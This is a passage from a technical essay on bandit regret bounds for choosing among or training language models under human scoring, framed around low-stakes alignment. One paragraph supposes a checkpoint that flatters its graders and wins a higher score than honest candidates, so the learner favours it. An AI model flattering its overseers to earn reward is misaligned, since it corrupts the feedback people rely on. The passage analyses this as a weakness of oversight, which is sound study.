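McMahan and Streeter obtained their bound with NEXP, a modified algorithm that solves a small optimization problem in each round to decide how to explore. The original EXP4 explores uniformly over all outputs, which for text would mean writing random tokens. According to *Information Capacity Regret Bounds for Bandits with Mediator Feedback* (Eldowa, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2024), EXP4 achieves the same rate without this uniform exploration. The learner explores by letting candidates act while it is still unsure about them, so it never has to write anything that no candidate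 would have written.

McMahan and Streeter tested the idea on a problem that resembles choosing among checkpoints. They trained 90 models to predict clicks on search advertisements, using different stretches of nine months of Google data and different amounts of regularization. Over the next three months, a bandit algorithm picked one advertisement per query using these models' recommendations. There were 3,567 advertisements and 19,713 rounds, but Google had shown at most 11 advertisements for any one query, so $S$ was at most 11.

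| Algorithm | Average regret per round | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| EXP4 with uniform exploration | 0.580 | 1.905 (vacuous) |
| EXP3, one arm per model | 0.143 | 0.303 |
| NEXP | 0.047 | 0.106 |

The best model earned 0.649 per round, while EXP4 earned almost nothing. Following the theory, EXP4 showed random advertisements in every round. The test replayed logs in which only advertisements that Google had shown could earn a reward, so its design left few relevant choices.

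### The same number as coverability

$S$ also appears in reinforcement learning theory, where it is called *coverability*. In *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022) asked how well a single sampling distribution $\mu$ can cover a class of policies. The coverage coefficient of $\mu$ is the largest ratio $\pi_i(y)/\mu(y)$ over all policies and outputs. Coverability is the smallest coefficient that any $\mu$ can achieve.

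For one prompt, coverability equals $S$. If we sample from $\mu(y)=m(y)/S$, where $m(y)$ is the highest probability that any policy gives $y$, no ratio exceeds $S$. Conversely, if some $\mu$ keeps every ratio at or below $C$, then $m(y)\le C\mu(y)$ for every output, and summing over outputs gives $S\le C$. In the three-policy example, the best $\mu$ gives the four outputs probabilities of about 0.39, 0.17, 0.11 and 0.33, and its coefficient is 1.8. The coefficient is 2.8 if we sample the outputs uniformly and 3 if we mix the policies equally.

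In their proof, McMahan and Streeter had already added this $\mu$ to their list of experts. When prompts vary, coverability is the average of $S$ over prompts. Xie and colleagues also showed that low coverability is enough for efficient exploration even when the learner does not know $\mu$, under an additional assumption about the functions it uses to predict reward.

If no candidate gives any text more than $C$ times its probability under the reference model, the identity gives $S\le C$, with the reference model serving as $\mu$. Every candidate has to satisfy this condition, so it is stronger than requiring the reference model to cover one good policy.

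This condition is demanding for long texts. If two checkpoints choose between two words at each of 500 positions, one with odds of 55 to 45 and the other with 45 to 55, most readers would struggle to tell their writing apart. But the overlap between their distributions over complete texts is at most $(2\sqrt{0.55\times0.45})^{500}\approx0.08$, so $S$ is at least 1.91 out of a maximum of 2. Small differences at each token add up until almost any text is much more likely under one checkpoint than under the other. $S$ measures disagreement about exact wording, so for answers of realistic length it will often be close to $N$ even when the candidates would earn similar scores.

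In that case, it is probably not worth computing every candidate's probability for every text. *Multiarmed Bandits With Limited Expert Advice* (2013) shows that when a learner consults only $M$ of the $N$ policies in each round, the best achievable regret is of order $\sqrt{\min\{K,M\}\,NT/M}$, up to logarithmic factors. For text, $M$ is always smaller than $K$, so this is $\sqrt{NT}$ whether the learner consults one policy or all of them, and consulting more helps only when the policies agree.

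Agreement between policies also helps only if the learner sees which text received the score. Eldowa and colleagues analyse a variant in which the learner observes a policy's average loss instead of one sampled output and its loss. For one family of policy sets, they prove that regret there is at least of order $\sqrt{NT}$, even as the policies become nearly identical. A developer who logs only an average satisfaction score for each checkpoint has this kind of feedback.

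### Sixty-four checkpoints, or every setting of an adapter

Suppose the candidates are 64 checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training) or one model under 64 different standing instructions. Then $S\le64$ and $S\ln N\le266$, however many texts are possible. Ignoring constants, average regret falls below 0.05 after about 100,000 rounds, or about 213,000 with the factor of 2 from the proof.

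In the running example with retraining after every decision, this guarantees regret of at most \$2.3 million over 100 million decisions, compared with the general bandit bound of $10^{255}$ dollars.

Full information is also feasible for a class this small. The developer can have all 64 candidates answer each prompt, score every answer and send only one to the user. Hedge then needs about 830 prompts to bring average regret below 0.05. That takes about 53,000 scores, a quarter of what the bandit bound requires, and users never see the answers of the candidates under test. This works only if an overseer can judge an answer without anyone acting on it. The faults in a proposed change to a live system may appear only after someone makes the change, and then Christiano's second case applies again.

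Regret guarantees require far more rounds when the class contains every model that training might produce. An *adapter* is a small set of extra weights that trainers adjust while the rest of the model stays fixed. With a million weights of 16 bits each, it has $N=2^{16{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, and $\ln N$ is about $1.1\times10^7$. Even with full information, Hedge would need 5.5 million rounds before its bound stopped being vacuous, slightly more than the 5.3 million episodes used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It would need 2.2 billion rounds to guarantee average regret below 0.05.

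Under bandit feedback, the result depends on $S$, whose value for such a class nobody knows. The class has far more settings than the $10^{500}$ texts of the earlier example, including settings that make the model write gibberish, so its size does not rule out an $S$ close to $K$. Chase and colleagues note that, in the worst case, regret stays proportional to $T$ until $T$ reaches the order of $K\ln(N/K)$. Even if $S$ were only 2, the EXP4 bound would need 18 billion rounds to get below 0.05.

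Counting settings overstates the difficulty because many settings produce practically the same model. A better analysis would count only differences in behaviour that affect the score. But Christiano wrote in his 2021 post *low stakes alignment* that for "messy model classes like neural networks" one usually can't prove much of interest.

### When every candidate is flawed

The guarantee for 64 checkpoints bounds the learner's loss relative to that of the best checkpoint. If the best checkpoint makes a \$10 mistake on 2% of prompts, it loses \$20 million over 100 million decisions, and the bound on the learner's total loss is \$22.3 million. With more rounds, the regret per decision shrinks toward zero, but the best checkpoint's 2% error rate stays the same. In Christiano's low-stakes argument, harm equals regret because the comparator is an aligned model. For this to hold with a finite list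 of candidates, the list must include an aligned model or something close to one.

Combining the candidates helps when they have different flaws, but it cannot remove a flaw they all share. If the prompts are sorted into ten topics, a composite policy can assign one of the 64 checkpoints to each topic. There are $64^{10}$ composites, about $10^{18}$, but on any given prompt they give at most 64 different distributions, so $S$ is still at most 64. Only $\ln N$ grows, from 4.2 to 41.6. Reaching an average regret of 0.05 then takes 2.1 million rounds, compared with more than $10^{22}$ if every composite were treated as a separate arm. A developer who does not know the best way to sort the prompts could include a thousand ways, which would add only 6.9 to $\ln N$.

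If the overseer rewards the flaw, a good regret bound makes things worse. Suppose 63 candidates are honest and always score 0.80, while the last one flatters its graders and always scores 0.85. After 5.3 million rounds, EXP4 guarantees average regret below 0.01, so its average score must be at least 0.84. This requires following the flattering candidate in at least 80% of rounds.

The comparison also becomes weaker if the candidates keep learning. McMahan and Streeter point out that when a policy's advice depends on the learner's earlier actions, the bound compares the learner with the advice the policy actually gave, not with what would have happened if the learner had followed it throughout. They describe an expert that gives perfect advice only if the learner follows it exactly for the first $k$ rounds. EXP4 could have low regret against the advice this expert actually gave without ever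 receiving its perfect advice. Checkpoints that keep training on the learner's data also give advice that depends on the learner's earlier actions.

### Choosing among language models

Recent work applies the finite-class approach mainly to *routing*, in which a program chooses which of several language models should answer a query. Each model is an arm, so the regret bounds don't depend on the number of possible texts. In *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback*, Wei, Pal and colleagues (2026) describe prompts by $d$ features and give the router a feedback budget of $m$ over $T$ rounds. With $N$ models, they prove regret of order $dT/\sqrt m$ under full information and $dT\sqrt{N/m}$ under bandit feedback, up to logarithmic factors. The bandit bound is larger by the usual factor of $\sqrt N$, which is only 2 with four models.

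The candidate sets are small. *Conversational Generalized Linear Bandits with Hybrid Feedback* (2026) routes among four models and cites earlier studies that used two, four and six. Its experiments show that a router that always picks the best model for a task can still have linear regret against the best model for each query, because another model sometimes correctly answers a query that the task's best model gets wrong. The study therefore mainly reports regret against the best model for each task. This standard is easier to meet, but it leaves out errors that a different model would have avoided.

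EXP4's guarantee, like EXP3's, holds on average over runs, but *Policy Regret for Embedding Model Routing* (2026) cites EXP4.P, a 2011 algorithm that achieves the original bound with high probability. The paper itself studies routing among embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers. Whereas it describes earlier routers as treating these models as black boxes, it assumes that rewards are linear and that the experts have low rank, which means roughly that a few shared directions account for their differences. It proves a regret bound for a policy gradient algorithm under these assumptions.

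## Rewards that are linear in a learned embedding

A learner that chooses among candidate policies is stuck with whatever flaws they all share. To compete with the best of all $K$ outputs on every prompt, it needs rewards with enough structure that the score of one text gives information about the others. The structure theorists understand best is linear. A fixed network turns each prompt and output into an *embedding* $\phi(x,y)$, a list of $d$ numbers, and the expected score is a weighted sum of them:

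$$r(x,y)=\theta^\star\!\cdot\phi(x,y)=\sum_{i=1}^d\theta^\star_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

The learner can compute the embedding of any text but does not know the weights $\theta^\star$. The last layer of a reward model computes a weighted sum of this kind, so the assumption fits a developer who freezes the rest of the model and refits only that layer. The assumption also requires that some choice of weights for that layer gives the overseer's average score for every possible text.

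If scores had no noise, the learner could score $d$ outputs with linearly independent embeddings and solve the resulting $d$ equations for the $d$ unknowns. The solution would predict the scores of all $10^{500}$ texts. With noise, the learner needs more samples but still has only $d$ unknowns to estimate.

### Regression with a bonus for rare directions

The standard algorithm is OFUL, by Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*. It estimates the weights by regularized least squares on all the scores so far:

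$$V_t=I+\sum_{s\le t}\phi_s\phi_s^\top,\qquad \hat\theta_t=V_t^{-1}\sum_{s\le t}r_s\,\phi_s$$

The matrix $V_t$ records how often the learner has tried each direction of the embedding space. The true weights lie, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and in all rounds at once, in an ellipsoid around the estimate:

$$\sqrt{(\hat\theta_t-\theta^\star)^\top V_t\,(\hat\theta_t-\theta^\star)}\;\le\; c_t=R\sqrt{2\ln\frac{\sqrt{\det V_t}}{\delta}}+S$$

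Here $R$ is the scale of the noise and $S$ is an upper limit on the length of $\theta^\star$. The ellipsoid is narrow in directions the learner has tried often and wide in the others. The prediction for any output, sampled or not, is therefore off by at most $c_t\,u_t(y)$, where $u_t(y)=\sqrt{\phi^\top V_t^{-1}\phi}$ measures how unfamiliar the output's direction is. OFUL picks the output with the highest *optimistic* score, $\hat\theta_t\cdot\phi+c_t\,u_t$, where the second term is a bonus for rarely tried directions.

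Suppose $d=2$, the learner has sampled 99 outputs with embedding $(1,0)$ and none in the other direction, and $c_t=0.5$. The regression estimate is $(0.6,0)$.

| Output | Embedding | Predicted score | Bonus | Optimistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.78 |

The learner samples C. If C scores 0.9, better than predicted, the estimate moves to about $(0.60,0.18)$. The predicted score of B rises from 0 to 0.18 and becomes less uncertain, even though the learner has never sampled B.

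### Why the bound contains d instead of K

If the ellipsoid contains $\theta^\star$, the best output's optimistic score is at least its true score, and the chosen output's optimistic score is at least as high. The chosen output's true score is at most $2c_tu_t$ below its optimistic score, so the regret in a round is at most $2c_tu_t$ and can be large only when the learner samples an unfamiliar output.

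It cannot keep finding unfamiliar things for long. Each sample multiplies the determinant of $V_t$ by exactly $1+u_t^2$. (In the example, it rises from 100 to about 136.6, and C had $u_t^2\approx0.366$.) But the determinant is the product of $d$ eigenvalues, and if embeddings have length at most 1, the eigenvalues sum to at most $d+T$. The product is largest when they are all equal, so $\det V_T\le(1+T/d)^d$. Taking logarithms and using $u^2\le2\ln(1+u^2)$ for $u\le1$ gives

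$$\sum_{t=1}^T u_t^2\;\le\;2d\ln\!\Big(1+\frac Td\Big)$$

*Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (2011), an earlier version of the work, proved this. With $d=4{,}096$ and 100 million rounds, the squared uncertainties sum to at most about 83,000, however many texts are possible. The $u_t$ themselves then sum to at most order $\sqrt{dT}$, up to logarithms. Since $c_t$ is of order $\sqrt d$, the regret is of order $d\sqrt T$.

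The available outputs may change in every round, so the bound covers changing prompts, even if an adversary chooses them. The comparator is the best output for each prompt. But the overseer's standards must stay fixed, whereas EXP4's guarantee allows arbitrary scores in every round.

No algorithm can improve on $d\sqrt T$ regret in general. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* gives this as the best achievable rate when the choices form a cube, and a rough calculation shows why. Let the embeddings be all the vectors with entries $\pm1/\sqrt d$, and let each unknown weight be $\pm\sqrt{d/T}$. Each coordinate then raises or lowers the score by $1/\sqrt T$. The learner sees only the noisy total, and it needs on the order of $T$ rounds to detect an effect of that size. It therefore gets a constant fraction of the $d$ signs wrong for most of the run, which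 adds about $d/\sqrt T$ to the regret per round, or $d\sqrt T$ in all.

Some regret bounds grow with $\sqrt d$ instead of $d$ but also depend on $\ln K$. *Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoff Functions* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2011) proves an upper bound of order $\sqrt{dT\ln^3 K}$, up to logarithms of $T$, and a lower bound of order $\sqrt{dT}$. For 100-token texts, $\ln^3 K$ is about 1.5 billion. This is larger than $d$ for any embedding of realistic size, so $d\sqrt T$ is the smaller bound.

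### An embedding with 4,096 dimensions

A language model with about seven billion weights typically has an embedding of dimension $d=4{,}096$. Ignoring logarithms and constants, the regret bound $d\sqrt T$ is vacuous for the first $d^2$ rounds, or about 17 million. The bound on average regret falls below 0.05 when $4{,}096/\sqrt T<0.05$, which takes about 7 billion rounds, over a thousand times the number of episodes used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In the running example with \$10 mistakes and retraining after every decision, the bound over 100 million decisions is about \$410 million out of a possible \$1 billion.

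This is an enormous improvement on $10^{250}$, but the logarithms matter. For scores between 0 and 1 (so $R=\tfrac12$), with $S=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the full bound that Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues prove still allows average regret of 1.4 after 7 billion rounds, which is vacuous because average regret can't exceed 1. The bound falls to 0.05 after about 13 trillion rounds. The experiment Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues ran used two dimensions and 10,000 rounds.

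The bound can be much better when embeddings vary in only a few directions. The radius $c_t$ depends on the determinant, and directions that no output uses add almost nothing to it. If all embeddings lay in a 100-dimensional subspace, $d$ would effectively be 100, and the simple calculation would give 4 million rounds instead of 7 billion. Real embeddings are probably in between, with a few directions accounting for most of the variation and many accounting for a little each.

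### When the linear model is slightly wrong

So far, the linear model has been exact. Suppose instead that some setting of the weights predicts the expected score of every output to within $\varepsilon$, say 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The learner can then lose far more than 0.01 per round.

Suppose the learner knows the scores of $d$ outputs, one along each axis of the embedding space. Another output has the embedding $(1,\dots,1)/\sqrt d$, so its predicted score is the sum of the $d$ known scores divided by $\sqrt d$. If each known score is off by $\varepsilon$ in the same direction, the prediction is off by $d\varepsilon/\sqrt d=\varepsilon\sqrt d$. For $d=4{,}096$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the prediction error is 0.64.

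*Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) proves that a learner can always keep the error to this order. The learner scores a well-chosen set of at most $4d\ln\ln d+16$ outputs, about 35,000 here, fits the weights by least squares and picks the output with the highest prediction. Without noise, this can bring the score within any margin larger than $2\varepsilon(1+\sqrt{2d})$ of the best output's score. With these numbers the margin is 1.83, more than the whole range of scores, so the guarantee is vacuous. The margin would fall below 0.05 only if $\varepsilon$ were less than 0.0003.

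Collecting more scores does not necessarily help, because the password problem from the general bandit setting can hide inside an almost linear model. A high-dimensional space has room for exponentially many directions that are nearly at right angles to each other. Give each of $k$ outputs one of these directions as its embedding. Let one secret output score $\alpha$ and all the others 0, and set $\theta^\star$ to $\alpha$ times the secret output's embedding. The linear prediction is then $\alpha$ for the secret output and close to 0 for the rest. As long as no two embeddings have an inner product above $\varepsilon/\alpha$, the linear model is correct to within $\varepsilon$, yet every score the learner sees is 0 until it happens to sample the secret output. The minimum number of queries for getting within $\alpha$ of the best output is

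$$\frac12\exp\!\left(\frac{d-1}{8}\Big(\frac\varepsilon\alpha\Big)^2\right)$$

| Required closeness $\alpha$ | Queries needed in the worst case, at least ($d=4{,}096$, $\varepsilon=0.01$) |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | $2\times10^{55}$ |
| 0.03 | $2.5\times10^{24}$ |
| 0.05 | 390 million |
| 0.10 | 84 |

The argument adapts one from *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019), which studies tasks with many steps. Its hard case is a tree of choices in which only one leaf earns a reward, much like a tree of tokens in which only one text passes. As with a language model, the whole tree is known and only the reward is unknown.

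With noisy scores and a single repeated prompt, Lattimore and colleagues prove that regret is at most of order

$$\sqrt{dT\ln(KT)}+\varepsilon T\sqrt d\,\ln T$$

The second term grows in proportion to $T$, so the bound on average regret never falls to zero. Ignoring the logarithm and the constant, the term allows regret of 0.64 per round, or \$640 million over 100 million decisions. Their lower bound for a run of that length is about 0.05 per round, or \$52 million. The unavoidable loss at this dimension therefore lies roughly between these figures, and even the lower one is about five times $\varepsilon$.

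When prompts change, the optimistic rule can fail outright even if the model is only slightly wrong. Lattimore and colleagues give an example with two dimensions and true weights $(\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)$. In the first half of the run, every prompt allows only one output, with embedding $(\varepsilon,0)$ or $(0,\varepsilon)$. Errors of size $\varepsilon$ are enough to reverse the sign of these small scores, so the regression settles near $(-\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. In the second half, the learner can choose between an output with embedding $(2,1)$, worth 0.5, and one worth 0. It predicts $-0.5$ for the better output, and the bonus is too small to make up the difference. It therefore picks the worse output every time and never gets the data that would correct the mistake. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, a run of 100 million rounds is long enough for this to happen. A larger bonus fixes the problem and gives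 regret of order $d\sqrt T+\varepsilon T\sqrt d$, up to logarithms, but it requires setting the bonus using $\varepsilon$, which must be known in advance. In 2019, they knew of no algorithm that achieved a similar bound without knowing $\varepsilon$.

Supervised learning avoids this difficulty: with the same embedding, ordinary regression reaches an average squared error of order $d/n+\varepsilon^2$ after $n$ examples, with no factor of $d$ on the $\varepsilon^2$. It is tested on the same kind of examples it was trained on, so a few bad predictions hardly change the average. A bandit learner looks for the output with the highest predicted score, which is often one whose score the model overestimates. A reward model that does well on held-out comparisons may still have a large $\varepsilon$, because $\varepsilon$ is the largest error on any text, including texts that nobody would normally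 write.

A larger embedding can reduce $\varepsilon$, but going from 4,096 to 16,384 dimensions doubles $\sqrt d$, so $\varepsilon$ must halve just to keep $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ the same. The number of rounds needed for the exact model also rises sixteenfold, to about 107 billion.

Du and colleagues argue that cases like the hidden password are not pathological, since almost any random choice of embedding directions produces one. But a reward model's embedding is learned rather than random, and training places texts with similar scores close together. This should make the worst case less likely for ordinary answers. When code passes its tests only if every character is right, however, a nearly linear model could still miss the one output that passes.

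### Searching the outputs and keeping the embedding fixed

OFUL has to find the output with the highest optimistic score among all $K$. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues note that this is NP-hard in general, so there is probably no efficient method. They also show that the learner needs to update its estimate only about $\ln T$ times, which cut computation by a factor of about 350 in their experiment. This does not help much with text, because each new prompt still requires a new search. The usual workaround is to sample a few outputs from the model and pick the best, but then the guarantee no longer covers outputs outside the sample.

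The proof also requires a fixed embedding that does not depend on the scores. If a developer trains the whole reward model, each update changes the embeddings of past outputs. The developer can recompute $V_t$ by running the old texts through the new network, but the new embedding has been fitted to the noise in the old scores. The regression errors then no longer average out as the proof assumes, and the ellipsoid may not contain $\theta^\star$. Freezing the reward network avoids this problem, but the policy then moves toward texts unlike those the network was trained on, where $\varepsilon$ may be larger.

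### Asking for a preference only when it is informative

A learner can use the same measure of uncertainty to decide when to ask a person for feedback. Ji, He and Gu (2024) do this for dueling bandits in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*. They assume that the probability of each preference depends on the difference between the two outputs' linear rewards. Their algorithm, APPO, computes the uncertainty $u$ for the difference between the two outputs' embeddings and asks for a preference only if $u$ exceeds a threshold $\Gamma$.

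The limit on total uncertainty also limits the number of questions. Each question adds at least $\Gamma^2$ to a sum that is at most about $d$, up to logarithms, so there are at most about $d/\Gamma^2$ questions. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest gap, over all prompts, between the best output and any worse one. The radius of the ellipsoid is of order $\sqrt d$, so setting $\Gamma$ to about $\Delta/\sqrt d$ makes the predictions in the remaining rounds accurate enough to identify the best output. This gives about $d^2/\Delta^2$ questions and a regret of order $d^2/\Delta$, neither of which grows with $T$.

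For text, $\Delta$ is likely to be tiny, because moving a comma can make an answer slightly worse. Even with $\Delta=0.1$ and $d=4{,}096$, the formula gives 1.7 billion questions. The algorithm also has to know $\Delta$ in advance. APPO draws the second output of each pair uniformly from all possible outputs, so a person would be comparing an answer with random tokens. The regret does not count this second output.

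The version that Ji and colleagues tested on a language model differs a good deal from the one they analysed. It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Their variant, ADPO, takes existing pairs of answers, asks for the human preference when the model is unsure, and otherwise trains on the model's own prediction. They applied it to Zephyr-7B-beta, whose usual preference dataset has about 62,000 comparisons. ADPO used about half as many preference labels as DPO and scored 0.35% higher on a collection of standard benchmarks. The experiment is evidence that many labels are redundant, but it doesn't test the regret bound, because the learner took its pairs of answers from a dataset instead of choosing what to write.

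Linear rewards also rule out cyclic preferences. In *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, Lee, Hong and colleagues allow such cycles by modelling a preference as an interaction between two embeddings. With a penalty for drifting from a reference policy and sampled outputs that cover the embedding space well enough, they prove regret of order $d^2\sqrt T$ or $\eta d^4(\ln T)^2$, whichever is smaller. For $d=4{,}096$, the first bound needs about $10^{17}$ rounds to reach an average regret of 0.05 per round. For a learner that explores first and then commits to a policy, they prove a rate with no explicit power of $d$. The dimension may still enter through the coverage condition, because if embeddings have length 1, the least-covered of $d$ directions accounts for at most $1/d$ of their average squared length.

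### Choosing among ready-made responses

Dai, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Agent Conversational Bandit Approach to Online Evaluation and Selection*, avoid both the search over all texts and the shifting embedding. Their system, MACO, starts from a finite set of responses that a language model has written under different prompts. Fixed text-embedding models from Google and OpenAI supply the features, and one unknown vector represents the user's taste. The user may have several devices, each with its own set of responses, and a server pools what the devices learn.

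In each phase of MACO, each device shows its remaining responses a set number of times and sends summary statistics to the server, which estimates the user's preferences by regression. The device then drops every response whose predicted score is more than $2^{1-p}/\sqrt M$ below the best, where $p$ is the phase number and $M$ is the number of devices. The cutoff halves with each phase, so the number of samples per phase roughly quadruples.

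If the remaining responses hardly vary in some direction of the embedding space, showing them to the user provides little information about that direction. MACO then queries the user directly about a key term that points in that direction, such as "humorous tone" or "C/C++". This form of exploration can reveal that a user dislikes jokes without first giving them a bad answer. It works only for qualities that a user can judge from a short description, so it would not reveal a hidden bug in a program.

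In tests with responses from Llama and GPT-4o, MACO outperformed the baselines by at least 8.29% across different numbers of responses and devices. Dai and colleagues also prove nearly matching upper and lower bounds on regret, measured against the best response in each device's set.

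## General reward classes: the eluder dimension and the decision-estimation coefficient

With linear rewards, the bandit bound does not depend on $K$ because the learner has to explore only the $d$ directions of the embedding. But developers usually train a reward model end to end as a neural network, and its scores are not linear in any fixed embedding. Let $\mathcal F$ be the set of reward functions that the learner considers possible, and assume that $\mathcal F$ contains the true reward function $f^\star$ (*realizability*). The question is which sets $\mathcal F$ allow a useful bound.

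In supervised learning, the size of the set is enough to answer this, because the number of examples a learner needs grows only with $\ln|\mathcal F|$. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, show that size is not enough when the learner has to choose among many outputs. They use the password problem, which has one reward function for each possible password. For 100-token texts, $\ln|\mathcal F|$ is only 1,151, but the learner still has to guess the right one. A useful measure has to capture how much the score of one output reveals about the others.

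### Counting surprises

Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy proposed such a measure in 2013, the *eluder dimension*. Li, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension*, use a slightly smaller version of it. Take the longest list of outputs $y_1,\dots,y_m$ for which $\mathcal F$ contains functions $f_1,\dots,f_m$ such that, for every $i$,

$$|f_i(y_i)-f^\star(y_i)|>\varepsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_{j<i}\big(f_i(y_j)-f^\star(y_j)\big)^2\le\varepsilon^2$$

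The second condition makes $f_i$ almost agree with the truth on all earlier outputs, so a learner who knows their rewards cannot rule it out. The first makes $f_i$ wrong about the next output, so that output can surprise the learner. The eluder dimension $\dim_E(\mathcal F,\varepsilon)$ is the largest possible length $m$ of such a list, over all $f^\star$ and all error scales of at least $\varepsilon$. It can't exceed the number of outputs or $|\mathcal F|-1$. When prompts vary, each $y$ stands for a prompt-output pair.

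For linear rewards without noise, the learner can mispredict an output's reward only if the output's embedding lies outside the span of the earlier ones, which happens at most $d$ times. Tolerating errors of size $\varepsilon$ adds a logarithmic factor, and Li and colleagues give upper and lower bounds on the eluder dimension of order $d\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. The explicit constants in *A Free Lunch from the Noise* (2021) give an eluder dimension of at most about 165,000 when $d=4{,}096$, $\varepsilon=0.05$, and weights and embeddings have length at most 1.

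The optimistic algorithm for linear rewards carries over to any finite class. After each round, the learner keeps every function that fits the past scores nearly as well as the best one does. It then writes the output to which any surviving function gives the highest score. With probability at least $1-\delta$, as Foster and Rakhlin prove, its regret is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\dim_E(\mathcal F,1/\sqrt T)\cdot T\,\ln(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}$$

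A linear class with $d$ weights of 16 bits each has $\ln|\mathcal F|$ proportional to $d$, so the formula gives $d\sqrt T$ again, up to logarithmic factors.

Suppose a surviving function overrates the sampled output by more than $\alpha$, and divide the past outputs into separate batches. If the scores in one batch are enough to predict the new output's score to within $\alpha$, the surviving function must have a total squared error above $\alpha^2$ on that batch. Survival limits its squared error over the whole past to some $B$ of order $\ln(|\mathcal F|/\delta)$, so at most $B/\alpha^2$ batches can predict the new score this well. A batch in which no output's score could be predicted to within $\alpha$ from the earlier ones contains at most $\dim_E$ outputs, so a long enough list of overrated outputs would include one that is predictable from more than $B/\alpha^2$ batches. Overestimates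 larger than $\alpha$ can therefore occur in at most $(B/\alpha^2+1)\dim_E$ rounds.

The eluder dimension also covers some nonlinear rewards. If an answer's chance of passing is an S-shaped function of a linear score, the bound on the eluder dimension grows by a factor of $(L/\mu)^2$, where $L$ and $\mu$ are the steepest and shallowest slopes of the curve. For the logistic curve with scores between $-5$ and $5$, pass rates run from 0.7% to 99.3% and the factor is about 1,400.

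Li and colleagues also found a class with a small eluder dimension that is far from linear. Each answer has 40 yes-or-no features and passes if an unknown subset of them contains an even number of yeses. The eluder dimension is at most 40 because these functions are linear in arithmetic modulo 2, but writing them as an increasing function of a linear score would take an embedding with about a million dimensions. Such examples seem to be rare, and *Statistical Complexity and Optimal Algorithms for Non-linear Ridge Bandits* (2023) describes measures of this type as working essentially for generalized linear models, which include the S-shaped example.

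### A single neuron can hide a password

The factor $(L/\mu)^2$ is infinite if the curve has a flat stretch. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), a standard component of neural networks, computes $\max(0,z)$ and is flat for all negative $z$. For rewards given by one such neuron, $f(\phi)=\max(0,\theta\cdot\phi+b)$, with $\|\theta\|^2+b^2\le R^2$, Li and colleagues prove

$$\dim_E(\mathcal F,\varepsilon)\;\ge\;\Big(\frac{R}{4\varepsilon}\Big)^{d/2}$$

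With $R=1$, $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $d=4{,}096$, this is about $10^{1431}$, counting every possible embedding. There are only $10^{500}$ texts of 100 tokens, so the worst case for them is $K$.

The proof encodes the password problem in the neuron. It uses embeddings of length 1, no two of which have an inner product above 0.9. For any one of them, $u$, the neuron $10\max(0,u\cdot\phi-0.9)$ gives the output with embedding $u$ a score of 1 and every other output a score of 0. Fewer than 1,500 dimensions are enough for $10^{500}$ such embeddings. In the nearly linear models discussed earlier, the password problem came from the model's error, but here it remains even though the reward model is exactly right for some setting of its weights.

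Dong, Yang and Ma (2021), in *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, independently proved a similar result, with an exponent of $d-1$ instead of $d/2$. They also proved that, in the worst case, any algorithm needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-(d-2)}$ samples to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best output, even if the scores have no noise. Smoothing the corner of the ReLU does not help, because the reward still has a large flat region and one tiny bump. An activation that rises everywhere makes a single neuron learnable, but two layers of such neurons can reproduce a ReLU, which makes the eluder dimension exponential again.

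Adding functions to a class can't reduce its eluder dimension. A reward network that can represent one of these neurons on top of well-separated embeddings therefore has an eluder dimension at least as large, and the regret bound is vacuous for any training run. The eluder dimension depends on every function the network could represent, and ordinary rewards are probably better behaved, as in the nearly linear case. To use that in a bound, someone would have to state it as a restriction on $\mathcal F$ and show that the restricted class still contains the true reward function.

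An overly flexible reward model can also cause the problem on its own. Dong and colleagues study an overseer whose scores are linear and an optimistic learner that also considers two-layer networks possible. The learner keeps trying outputs where a network could have a hidden bump, although the linear scores have none. Each failure rules out only a tiny fraction of the networks, so the search takes exponentially many rounds.

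They propose settling for an approximate local maximum, a choice that small changes can't improve much. For smooth, noise-free rewards on a continuous space, their algorithm ViOlin has regret of order $T^{3/4}/\varepsilon^2$ against the worst such local maximum for two-layer networks. One could apply this idea to a language model's weights instead of its texts. This standard resembles Christiano's suggestion of comparing the system with the best model that training can find, but is weaker, since a local maximum may be much worse than one that training could reach from another starting point.

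### One good output, one bad output

A problem can be easy even when its eluder dimension is exponential. In one class of rewards, at most one secret output scores 1 and all others score 0. In a second class, at most one secret output scores 0 and all others score 1. If there is in fact no secret output, the learner can try the $K$ outputs in any order, and each could still be the exception until the learner tries it. Both classes therefore have an eluder dimension of exactly $K$.

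The first class is the password problem, where finding the good output takes about $K/2$ guesses on average. In the second class, random play loses only $1/K$ per round on average, so its total expected loss over 100 million rounds with $K=10^{500}$ is $10^{-492}$. With a single repeated prompt, a learner can guarantee a total regret of at most 1 by repeating the first output that passes.

The eluder dimension does not distinguish the two cases because it uses the *absolute* difference between $f_i$ and $f^\star$. Regret comes from outputs that the learner overrates. In the second class, the alternatives that remain possible mostly make untried outputs look worse than they are, so a learner that has found a good output has no reason to check them. The eluder dimension therefore gives an upper bound on regret that can be too large by nearly any factor.

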